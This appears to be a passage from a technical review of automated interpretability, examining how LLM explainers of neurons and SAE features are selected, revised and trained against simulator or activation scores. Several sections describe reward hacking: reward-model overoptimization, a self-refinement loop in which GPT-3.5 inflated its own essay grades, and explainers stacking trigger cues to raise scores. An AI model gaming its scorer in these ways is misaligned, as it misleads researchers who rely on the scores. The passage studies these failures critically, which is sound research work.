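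The team then fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. For the final database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates per neuron, separately for positive and negative activations, and the second simulator chose among them. The whole procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, three quarters of which went to writing the candidates.

Selection is most useful in cases like one of their examples, where five candidates for a neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the others described technical terms, capital letters or mentions of stability. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.35, three times the spread in the worked example, and chance alone seems unlikely to produce such a gap. When one candidate contains a rule that the others lack, most of the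 gain is probably real. This is more likely when the candidates are varied, so the team varied the excerpts and the sample answer in the prompt. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, which the team attributes to less varied candidates.

As the number of candidates grew, the average score of the best label rose quickly at first and then flattened. A power law fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. After fine-tuning, the explainer's best of 50 labels scored as high as the original explainer's best of 150.

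These scores came from the same simulator and contexts used to select the labels, so a smooth rise is weak evidence of better labels. In the worked example, the winning score would rise just as smoothly if all the candidates were equally good and their scores differed only because of chance and quirks.

Choosing a label and reporting its score on the same contexts can inflate the score. Choi and colleagues checked for this on 100 random neurons by comparing the chosen labels' scores on the choosing set and a test set. The scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, so the choice of contexts inflated them only modestly at 25 candidates. This check cannot detect labels that benefit from the simulator's quirks, because the same simulator graded both sets.

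They nevertheless reported most results on the same data they had used to choose the labels, because grading again would have taken more compute. Testing the winning label of every neuron would have taken 116 GPU hours, which is 4% of the 2,891 hours already used for simulation. In general, grading the winner of 25 candidates again on another equally large set adds one run to the original 25.

The research team compared the explainer's labels with a human expert's on 100 neurons. The expert was a team member whose trial labels had scored consistently higher than those of three other people. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, and wrote about three labels per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. For each neuron, the team picked the best label from each source on the choosing set and graded it on the test set. The explainer's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55,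 and the explainer's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The explainer had the advantage of more attempts. Under the assumptions of the worked example, two equally good writers would end up 0.09 apart on fresh contexts if one wrote 25 candidates and the other wrote 3, and only about 0.025 of that gap would be real. The expert's revisions complicate the comparison, but the result doesn't show that the explainer's typical label is better than a person's.

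Choi and colleagues also scored the labels with a second simulator, a larger Llama model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. The explainer's labels scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. The explainer's lead is smaller in absolute terms than with the fine-tuned simulator but about the same relative to the expert's score, which suggests that the lead does not come mainly from quirks of the fine-tuned simulator. The evidence would be stronger if the second simulator were not also a Llama model. The comparison also includes no unselected labels from the explainer, so it doesn't isolate the gain from selection.

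Choi and colleagues warned that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns that raise the scores of labels people find harder to interpret. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) trained a small scorer on text snippets from Neuronpedia, nearly all of which had the strongest activation in the middle. When Chen trained the same type of scorer without any explanations, it reached 83% of the original's score on held-out snippets. Choi and colleagues did not centre their excerpts in this way, so their simulator could not use the shortcut of predicting the strongest activation in the middle. But any fine-tuned scorer can learn regularities in its test texts, and doing so raises the scores of good and bad labels alike.

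### What followed

Researchers have since begun to define the correct explanation as the one with the highest simulator score. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) define a feature's explanation as the text that maximizes the correlation between simulated and true activations, but in practice they trained their explainers on existing labels from Neuronpedia. Transluce has released the simulator they used for scoring.

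Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain its own SAE features, scored 45.1 on this simulator, and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3, where 100 is a perfect correlation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the Neuronpedia labels. That is plausible, but the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so the explainer may just have learned the wording that the simulator handles best.

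One baseline involves selection. An untrained model described each feature at five input strengths, and the researchers were careful to report the best of the five results as an upper bound. On the simulator, this baseline beat one that copies the label of the most similar training feature (36.4 against 33.7). It did much worse when a language model compared labels with the Neuronpedia originals (40.1 against 58.5). That comparison favours copied labels because they also come from Neuronpedia, so the true difference between the baselines may lie somewhere between the two results.

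Other researchers have moved on to stronger methods. Liu et al. criticize best-of-k sampling because it has no feedback loop, and revise their labels instead. He et al. train their explainer and also tested its labels on people. Three annotators read each label and guessed which of two texts activated the feature. They were right for 43.67 out of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

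### Can selection make labels worse?

In the worked example, adding candidates always helps, if only a little, but research on chatbots shows that it doesn't always. Chatbot developers train reward models to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use them to select better answers or train chatbots to produce them. A reward model plays the same role for chatbot answers as a scorer does for feature explanations.

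Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this optimization gets stronger. Since human judgments are expensive, they let a large reward model define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these to select answers. To compare different amounts of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n sampling it is

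KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that score lower than a given one. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. It assumes no ties, and it depends only on the ranks of the scores, not on how good the scorer is. The divergence is 2.0 for the best of 20, 2.9 for the best of 50 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The factor is at most n, so a label that the explainer writes once in 1,000 attempts can win at most 2% of the time among 20 candidates.

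With d = √KL, the true reward in their best-of-n experiments followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

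Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the winning answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data. Something similar could happen with labels. Suppose one in 200 labels in the worked example contains a phrase that always earns the label a score of 0.90, although the label's true quality is 0.10. The winner's expected quality would peak at 0.42 with about seven candidates. With 30 candidates, the winner would on average be no better than a label picked at random. With 100, its expected quality would be 0.32, although the average winning score would have risen to 0.77.

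Newer experiments confirm the pattern on problems with objectively correct answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When they penalized answers unlike the model's typical output, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. Penalizing unusual labels might work the same way, but it could also remove a correct label for an unusual feature.

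The quality of the scorer limits how many candidates are useful. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory treats selection as choosing among draws from a normal distribution, much like the worked example, and implies that the divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of training data. This scaling law may not apply to a prompted simulator, which has not been trained on such comparisons.

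Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction once. Their method for finding the best n needs some examples with known true rewards. A researcher could label examples by having an independent scorer grade the winning explanations for a sample of features at several values of n. But the average true reward over many features can change direction more than once, because each feature may peak at a different n.

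Nobody seems to have published a curve of this kind for feature explanations. Choi and colleagues published a curve, but it tracks only the score from the simulator used to pick the explanations.

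## Revising an explanation with the scorer's feedback

Unlike best-of-n sampling, revision gives the explainer feedback on what was wrong with its labels. In each round, the explainer proposes a label, a program tests it, and the explainer uses the result to rewrite the label. The program then keeps the new version or returns to the old one.

### Evidence or only a score

The success of this loop depends mostly on the feedback the explainer receives between rounds. For example, the label "the word stop" is too broad for the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Feedback that the feature did not activate on "the bus stop" but activated strongly on "don't stop" gives the explainer new evidence about the feature, which it can use to identify the missing condition.

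A score alone contains much less information. If the explainer learns only that the label was right about seven of ten texts, it can't tell which of the 120 possible sets of three texts the label got wrong. It can still try other wordings and keep those that score higher, but then it also learns from the scorer's errors. In the worked example for best-of-n sampling, only a fifth of a label's lead was real and about half came from quirks, so the explainer would mainly learn which wordings the scorer rewards. One example of score feedback is the ranked list of earlier explanations that Liu and colleagues give NeuronScope's reviser.

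Once the explainer has seen a text, that text can no longer test the label, because the explainer can add an exception for it, such as "except in 'the bus stop'". New texts avoid this problem, but many systems write them from the label itself, so revising the label also changes the test. As with generation scores, such a test can't show what the label leaves out.

### OpenAI's revisions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its labels, then had it revise the labels based on the neurons' activations on those counterexamples. They reported that this raised the scores. The activations gave GPT-4 evidence about what each neuron responds to, and they addressed a weakness the team had noticed, which was that the labels were too broad.

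Their usual score could barely rise after such a correction, because "the word stop" already scores close to 1 on a top-and-random sample. The increase in score after revision is therefore a poor measure of how much the counterexamples improved the explanation. The team also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those they had tested, because the explanations only describe a correlation.

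### Changing the feature to fit the label

The same team also tried the reverse, searching the model for directions that are easy to explain. A direction v has the activation aᵢ = v · xᵢ on token i, where xᵢ is the model's activation vector. Atkinson and Feucht describe the search as a two-step loop that starts from a random direction. First, GPT-4 writes an explanation of the direction and simulates the activations sᵢ from it. The program then holds sᵢ fixed and adjusts v to increase the correlation between v · xᵢ and sᵢ. The loop repeats with the new direction.

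In layer 10, the resulting directions had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in that layer. About 98.5% of neurons score below 0.718.

Label revision changes only the text, but this search also changes the feature to fit the simulator, so these figures don't mean that the explainer became better at describing the model. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly predicts some activation on every capitalized word. For a fixed neuron, this error lowers the score. The search can remove the error by finding a direction that does respond to capitalized words. The label may then be accurate, but the search selected that direction because GPT-4 could predict it. The result shows that explainable directions exist, but leaves open whether the model uses them.

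A direction can also fit its sample by chance. If it has d adjustable weights and the sample has N independent tokens, with N larger than d, the best-fitting direction reaches a squared correlation of about d/N even with an unrelated pattern. With 1,600 weights and 16,000 tokens, that is a correlation of about 0.32. Testing on fresh text would remove this effect, but not the preference for directions that suit the simulator.

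### SAGE

More recent systems have an agent run the loop, a language model that designs its own experiments and acts on the results. For example, *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 in every role. It reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text and measures the feature's activation on it. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different text. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

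For one feature in the model Qwen3-4B, the baseline label was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". The explainer could not have learned this directly from a score. But the final label also includes the phrase "moderate activations with occasional spillover", which is consistent with almost any exception.

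Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method on 120 features from three models, ten per layer. They used two scores. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature above half its maximum in the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out contexts.

| Mean over the 12 layers tested | Neuronpedia | SAGE | Gain |
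|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The sentences for generative accuracy are new, but the test is of the kind that SAGE uses to revise its labels, and it doesn't penalize incomplete ones. The simulator plays no part in the loop, so the gain of 0.07 is better evidence that the explanations improved. (The two scores have different scales, so the difference between the gains doesn't measure a false gain.)

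Even the smaller gain is uncertain. It averages only 0.02 on Qwen3-4B, and one of that model's four layers shows no gain. SAGE also makes many more model calls than a single-pass method. A fairer comparison would let the single-pass explainer use the same number of calls to write many labels and pick the best. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

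### The dual-end agent

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than NeuronScope, introduces an agent called DAFI. DAFI describes what activates a feature, what the model tends to write when researchers amplify it, and how the two are connected. For instance, one feature responds to tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

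DAFI can collect evidence that a fixed set of examples lacks. For one feature, it ran 255,994 tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary through the model one at a time, and none activated the feature. When it put "Despite" in front of each token, 39 activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

Three scores guide the revisions:

- The input score combines two shares. One is the share of prompts written from the label that activate the feature, and the other is the share of prompts just outside the label that don't. Each must reach 0.8.
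- The output score measures how well the description matches the tokens that become more likely when researchers amplify the feature. It must reach 0.5.
- The functional score is a model's rating, from 1 to 5, of the explanation that connects the two ends. It must reach 4.

DAFI stops when a feature passes all three tests or after ten rounds. On 250 features, it averaged 2.92 rounds, and the share of features that passed all three rose from 8% to 80%. The mean input score rose from 0.83 to 0.93, the output score from 0.33 to 0.70, and the functional score from 3.0 to 4.0. The next table compares each feature's first explanation with the one DAFI finally selected.

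| Score | Improved | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker share of the input score | 35.2% | 64.4% | 0.4% |
| Output score | 69.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Functional score | 55.2% | 38.4% | 6.4% |

All these figures come from the scores that DAFI used to revise its explanations, decide when to stop and choose the best version. The small number of declines is therefore weak evidence that revision is safe. DAFI replaces a version only with one that ranks higher, so a score can fall only if something else about the explanation improved. If the scores were pure noise and every feature had one original and two revisions, keeping the highest-scoring version would "improve" two thirds of the features and worsen none.

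DAFI stopped revising as soon as a feature passed, so many features ended up just above the output threshold of 0.5. After revision, raising the threshold to 0.6 would have reduced the number of features passing all three tests by 43, while lowering it to 0.4 would have added only 2. Before revision, the same changes would have removed 9 features and added 8. The features' improvement may be real, but the pass rate depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

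Stopping at the first pass also favours labels that pass by chance. The published averages suggest that DAFI writes five prompts of each kind, so four correct results out of five are enough. A label whose prompts behave as predicted only 60% of the time has an 11% chance of passing both parts of the input test. If the agent retries with new prompts but doesn't improve the label, the chance of at least one pass is 30% after three attempts and 70% after ten. DAFI makes a chance pass less likely when it writes harder prompts for the next round.

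A label can also be incomplete despite a perfect input score. For one feature, DAFI's scan found the strongest activation on "InThe", followed by "inthe" and Italian words such as "nella". Neuronpedia's examples were mostly of the English word "the". A label that mentioned only Italian prepositional articles passed every prompt in the input test. Prompts that fall just outside a label's description can expose such an omission, but only if the agent happens to choose the right ones.

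Liu and colleagues had already seen explanations exploit an earlier output score, which measured how many of the ten most promoted tokens a description covered. A broad description could cover them all. The current score uses 30 promoted and 30 suppressed tokens and subtracts a penalty for suppressed tokens that fit the description. Suppose amplifying a feature raises the model's raw scores for "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" scores 1, and "adjectives" scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The penalty correctly ranks "adjectives" lower, although that description would still pass. The score also doesn't penalize a description for covering words that the feature doesn't affect.

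DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes, revises and grades the explanations, so the team had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, regrade the final ones on the same evidence. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. Their output scores differed by 0.129 on average, so their mean output scores can't be further apart than that. If the regraded explanations are representative, at least 0.24 of the 0.37 gain in the output score would remain with GPT-5.6 Sol as the final judge.

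DeepSeek's quirks as a judge therefore can't explain most of the gain. The evidence could still make the explanations look better than they are, because DAFI can change the prompts and the amplification strength until its description fits. Two of the researchers rated 40 explanations without seeing the scores, and their pass decisions on the functional score matched DeepSeek's in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. This agreement supports the functional score as a measure, but the researchers didn't compare explanations before and after revision.

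Liu and colleagues also report that the pass rate on 50 "held-out" features rose from 58% to 92% as DAFI accumulated strategies from earlier features. "Held-out" here refers to features, not contexts. The result shows that the strategies work on new features, but some may be strategies for passing the tests.

### A win rate that chance could produce

*InterpAgent*, a similar system, tests each label on new prompts and ranks the original against up to four revisions on seven measures. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that a revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

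These numbers don't strongly support revision, because the original label competed against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that rate, and with GPT-4o mini the original won more often than chance predicts. The ranking also uses the same measures as the revision loop.

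Some corrections still look real. The original label for one feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels correctly described the texts as informal French. A direct comparison between the original labels and one revision, chosen in advance, would show how common such corrections are.

### When one model writes and grades

Using the same model as writer and judge also risks reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without achieving the goal behind it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using essays. Reward hacking is usually discussed in connection with training, but they found it in a revision loop that left the model's weights unchanged.

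The researchers took 23 college application essays and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revise every essay five times. A second copy of the same model graded each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Each copy received either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. For comparison, three people graded each essay using the same criteria, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

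With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge. The inflation was greatest when the writer and judge both saw three previous rounds. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant.

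In the second revision of an essay in one published series, GPT-3.5 reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The judge then raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 left the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the details score from 9 to 7.

GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the problem was milder because the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, and the size of the effect may be quite different today. The analogy with feature explanations is also incomplete, because a program can measure whether a feature activates on a text but can't measure the quality of an essay. A loop built on activation measurements therefore has a check that the essay writer lacked. The analogy fits best where a model's judgment decides the score, as with DAFI's functional score, or where the explainer sees only scores.

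### Choices for the loop

The explainer should see texts and activations, but not the score or the scorer's comments. It needs both texts that the label wrongly covers and activating texts that it misses. The missed texts have to come from real data or from a search that doesn't depend on the label. To find texts that the label wrongly covers, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for close negatives by similarity, which they combine with a tree-based reviser. If a model grades the labels, it should see each one without the history of earlier attempts.

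A loop should stop when new tests no longer reveal errors, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance by the researcher. InterpAgent's stopping rule includes the first condition. The limit can be low, since DAFI recorded at most two rounds for 145 of its 250 features. If the loop has to stop at a threshold, one more test with new prompts and no retries removes most lucky passes. In the example above, it would reduce the chance that the poor label is accepted within ten attempts from 70% to 8%. A good label whose prompts behave as predicted 95% of the time would still have a 96% chance of passing both parts of the extra test.

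The last version isn't always the best, and the one that scored highest in the loop may have done so by luck. It is safer to pick one revision and compare it with the original on contexts the explainer has never seen. Only contexts where the two explanations give different predictions matter. If there are 16 of these, the revision should be right on at least 12, because equally good explanations would produce that result less than 4% of the time. If it is right on fewer, the original is the better choice unless the revision corrects an error the researcher can confirm in the activations.

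## Training an explainer to write labels that trigger the feature

Selecting and revising labels doesn't change the explainer, so the work must be repeated for every feature. Training the explainer can carry over what works on one feature to others. SAEExplainer (He et al., June 2026) used a generation score as the reward, and the trained explainer wrote higher-scoring labels for features that weren't in its training data. It is harder to tell how much of that gain comes from describing the features better and how much from writing labels that produce high activations.

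### From a direction to a pair of labels

SAEExplainer doesn't read any of the texts that activate a feature. Its only information is the feature's direction v in the target model. The explainer is an instruction-tuned version of that same model, so the two work with vectors of the same size. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the explainer's second layer a program adds the direction to the activation h at that position:

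h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The factor in brackets makes the added vector as long as h.

An untrained model can do little with such an input, so training starts with imitating existing labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues fine-tuned the explainer on 20,000 directions per layer, each paired with its default Neuronpedia label, written by GPT-4o-mini.

Training with the reward uses another 10,000 features. The explainer writes six candidate labels for each feature, and a language model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words from each label. A label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. One round requires 240,000 texts.

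The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is the best of those that score at least 15% lower, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. With scores of 40, 38, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the pair would be the labels that scored 40 and 33. Pairing labels with such close scores trains the explainer on fine distinctions, but it also means that many pairs are determined by chance. If all six labels were equally good, and the activations of their texts varied around the same mean with a standard deviation of 25%, the best and worst scores would still typically differ by about 30%. The filter keeps any feature where they differ by at least 10%.

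These accidental preferences mostly cancel out over thousands of features, but a wording habit that raises the highest activation on many features does not.

The filter also drops features for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, so the explainer gets no correction on the features it describes worst.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred text of each pair and less likely to write the rejected one. Let x be the prompt with the injected feature, y₊ the preferred label and y₋ the rejected one. The explainer in training gives a label y the probability π(y|x), and a frozen copy from the start of the round gives it π₀(y|x). The loss is the average over all pairs of

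−log σ( β · log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred label and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 at β = 0.1, the value in the first round. A larger β reaches the same loss with a smaller departure from the frozen copy.

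This loss uses only the order of the two scores, so it treats a pair of labels scoring 135 and 110 the same as a pair scoring 20 and 0. It favors the label with the higher activation, no matter how high both activations already are. The loss can also fall while both labels become less probable, as long as the rejected label's probability falls faster. Probability then moves to other labels that nobody has scored.

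The second round partly corrects for this, because the improved explainer writes new candidates and the program scores them. The first-round model becomes the new frozen copy, and β rises to 0.15. In all but one of the tested layers, the second round used the same features as the first.

The whole procedure takes roughly ten hours on one GPU for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, and most of that time is spent scoring candidates.

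### Scores on unseen features

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 unseen features per layer, in two layers each of three models. They used three main measures:

- Generative accuracy, the measure that SAGE also used, is the share of texts written from the label that activate the feature strongly.
- The input score is the share of labels for which five texts written to fit the label activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated texts.
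- For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues phrases such as "I think". A judge reads the results beside two sets made with random features amplified, and uses the label to pick the right set. Guessing would give 33%.

The table shows the published results averaged over the six layers. Activation Oracles is an explainer that other researchers trained to answer questions about activations. The other three baselines are labels from Neuronpedia.

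| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 23.4% | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| Neuronpedia, default | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

SAEExplainer came first in 16 of the 18 comparisons that make up these averages. Its lead over the default labels on generative accuracy was well beyond chance. In layer 15 of Llama, it was 24.5 points (95% interval 20.2 to 28.8). The lead on the output score was 6.7 points (interval 0.7 to 12.7).

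The lead over the stronger labels is less secure. SAEExplainer beats GPT-5 on generative accuracy in that layer by 5.9 points in the significance test, but by only 3.9 in the main results, because GPT-5's score is higher there. Claude trails by just 2.7 points in the main results and isn't included in the test.

An ablation in the same layer measured the stages of training separately. The first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26 points, the input score by 20.33 and the output score by 5. The second round raised all three slightly more. The final generative accuracy was 58.4%, so the explainer must have scored below 32.4% after imitation alone. That is slightly worse than the 33.9% scored by the labels it had copied, so nearly all the gain in generative accuracy came from the reward.

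### Why the gains shrink away from the reward

Generative accuracy closely resembles the reward because both depend on the feature's activations on short texts that a model writes from the label. The input score also uses such texts, but a weak activation can be enough to pass. The output score does not use texts written from the label.

The gains shrink in that order. Perhaps part of what the explainer learned raises only the reward and similar scores. Or the input and output scores may be harder to raise, in which case better labels would produce the same pattern without any training on the reward.

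The labels written by Claude and GPT-5 can help decide the question, because neither model was trained on this reward. The next table compares the gains in layer 15 of Llama.

| Change | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels to Claude's | +21.7 | +12.3 | +2.3 |
| Default labels to GPT-5's | +20.5 | +14.3 | +0.7 |
| Imitation to first round of DPO | +26.0 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

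DPO's gains fall off slightly more slowly than those of Claude and GPT-5. They should fall off faster if DPO had mainly taught tricks for raising the reward. With 300 features, the output gains are too uncertain to rank, but they provide no evidence that DPO's gains are unusually narrow.

The output score seems hard to raise. A judge who can't use a label still guesses right a third of the time, so making 7.5% of the features recognizable adds only 5 points. Some features may also have no effect that a reader could recognize. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, no source of labels scored above 40%. A label that correctly describes what triggers a feature also may not describe what the feature does to the output. In the deepest layers tested in Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer's input score stayed above 80% while its output score fell to its lowest level.

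But another ablation suggests a real trade-off between generative accuracy and output score. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 to 10, which strengthens selection for high activation. With each increase, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They conclude that optimizing strictly for the highest activation narrows the labels' meaning, and they chose six candidates as a compromise. They also describe the scores as relatively stable across the three settings. In another layer, output scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a small decline could be noise.

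Most of the shrinkage probably comes from the measures, and some from the reward. However, the comparison with Claude and GPT-5 can't show whether texts written from detailed labels produce unnaturally high activations, because both models would benefit from that too.

The evaluation used gpt-5.4-mini throughout, but the paper doesn't identify the "Generator LLM" that wrote the training texts. If they were the same model, the explainer may have learned which wordings lead gpt-5.4-mini to write strongly activating texts, and the evaluation would count this as a better explanation. The text writer's instructions also favour labels that quote their triggers. In training, the instructions were to write extremely concrete texts, and for the input score they were to use the words of the explanation and interpret it literally.

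### The Dart label

The feature whose default label wrongly described web development is in Gemma 2 9B. SAEExplainer's label for it named the Dart programming language, its "dart:core" library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, and the concepts "async" and "Future". The text written from this label reached an activation of 135.54, compared with the highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature, 80.589.

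He et al. take this as definitive confirmation that their method goes beyond the labels it started from. The label is certainly better than the one about web development. The record is weaker evidence, because 80.589 is only the highest value among the texts Neuronpedia had processed. Exceeding it by 68% means the new text is unlike any of those texts.

This could happen because the text is a single sentence about a code comment that contains every item on the label's list. An SAE feature measures how far an activation vector points in a certain direction, so several cues that each push the vector that way can together produce a higher activation than any of them alone. Ordinary Dart code may contain one or two of these cues within a few lines, but rarely all of them in one sentence.

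In the other, similar example, the label describes film titles containing the word "Hates", and the text lists three invented ones. The feature's activation reached 12.44, more than four times the recorded maximum of 2.969.

This kind of stacking defeats a safeguard against hedged labels. Generative accuracy averages over texts, which penalizes wrong guesses only if different texts use different items from the label. When the writer puts every item into every text, one correct item can trigger the feature in all of them.

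Deleting the cues from the Dart text one at a time would show which of them matter. If the activation hardly changes without "Zone", that cue is unnecessary. If it falls a little with each deletion, the record activation comes from the cues' combined effect. A text written from only the label "the Dart programming language" would show whether the rest of the list is needed.

The reward doesn't necessarily cause the long lists. In the published examples, most labels for Gemma 2 27B quote several trigger words, but labels for the two smaller models rarely do. The explainer may have learned to list trigger words from the labels it imitated.

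Capping the reward at the recorded maximum would remove the incentive to exceed it. Two labels that reach the cap would tie, and the program could leave them out of the training pairs.

A test that works in both directions would go further. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *SAEExplainer*, uses one to train an explainer for reward models. Each explanation names a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. An explanation counts as preferred only if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers raises that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's reward. For one reward model, 65.3% of a trained explainer's explanations passed the addition test, but about a quarter of those failed the removal test, leaving 48.4% that passed both.

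SAEExplainer's reward corresponds only to the addition test. The missing removal test would delete what the label describes from a real text that activates the feature, then check that the activation falls. A label full of cues that rarely occur in such texts would fail because there would be nothing to delete.

### Signs of real improvement

Several results suggest that the labels improved as descriptions. Training excluded the 300 test features in each layer, so the explainer can't have memorized labels that happened to work for them. It could still have learned a habit of wording that works on most features.

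The changes between stages are often sensible. For one Llama feature, the imitation stage produced a label about naval ships and their specifications, with a generative accuracy of zero. After two rounds of DPO, the label described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly in the Royal Navy, including their cancellation and fate. All the texts generated from this label activated the feature strongly. The first label was clearly too broad for strong activations, but the new one could still be too narrow, since texts about the Royal Navy don't test whether the feature responds equally to cancelled American ships.

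SAEExplainer also gave near-identical labels to different features less often than the baseline did (3.74% against 15.92%). This eases the problem McCann described, where one generic label fits dozens of features. But distinct labels can still be wrong, and a reward for specific triggers would make wrong labels more distinct too.

The low activation on contrasting texts is weaker evidence than it looks. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, mean activation on these texts was 0.47 for SAEExplainer's labels and 0.62 for the default labels, compared with 28.72 and 19.01 on texts meant to activate the feature. But the prompt asked for contrasting texts "completely unrelated" to the label, so a label that is much too broad can pass this test, as it can with random negatives. Dart code without "async" or "Future", or asynchronous code in another language, would make a harder test.

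The human test used real texts, and its non-activating texts resembled the activating ones. SAEExplainer's labels led to 43.67 correct answers out of 50, compared with 40.67 for Claude's, 37.33 for GPT's and 31.00 for the default labels. The lead over the default labels is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 50 features, the three-answer lead over Claude's labels could easily be. The activating texts were all strong examples, so the test can't detect whether a label leaves out weaker ones.

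### Explainers that imitate labels

An explainer can also learn from existing labels. Training raises the probability of each word in the given label and doesn't reward the explainer for the activations its own labels produce. It therefore doesn't push the explainer to pack its labels with text that triggers the feature, but the explainer learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models in this way on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels per layer. They first had a language model filter the labels for specificity and for how well the activating texts supported them. On held-out features that met the training standard, a judge found that the best configuration's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time.

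This measure can't show an improvement over the original labels. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting and eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever", the most strongly activating word in every example. A strict judge could count "forever" as an error. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their explainer may inherit mistakes from its training labels and that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They could not compare their explainer directly with SAEExplainer because it uses different models and SAEs, and they could not find its trained models and data publicly.

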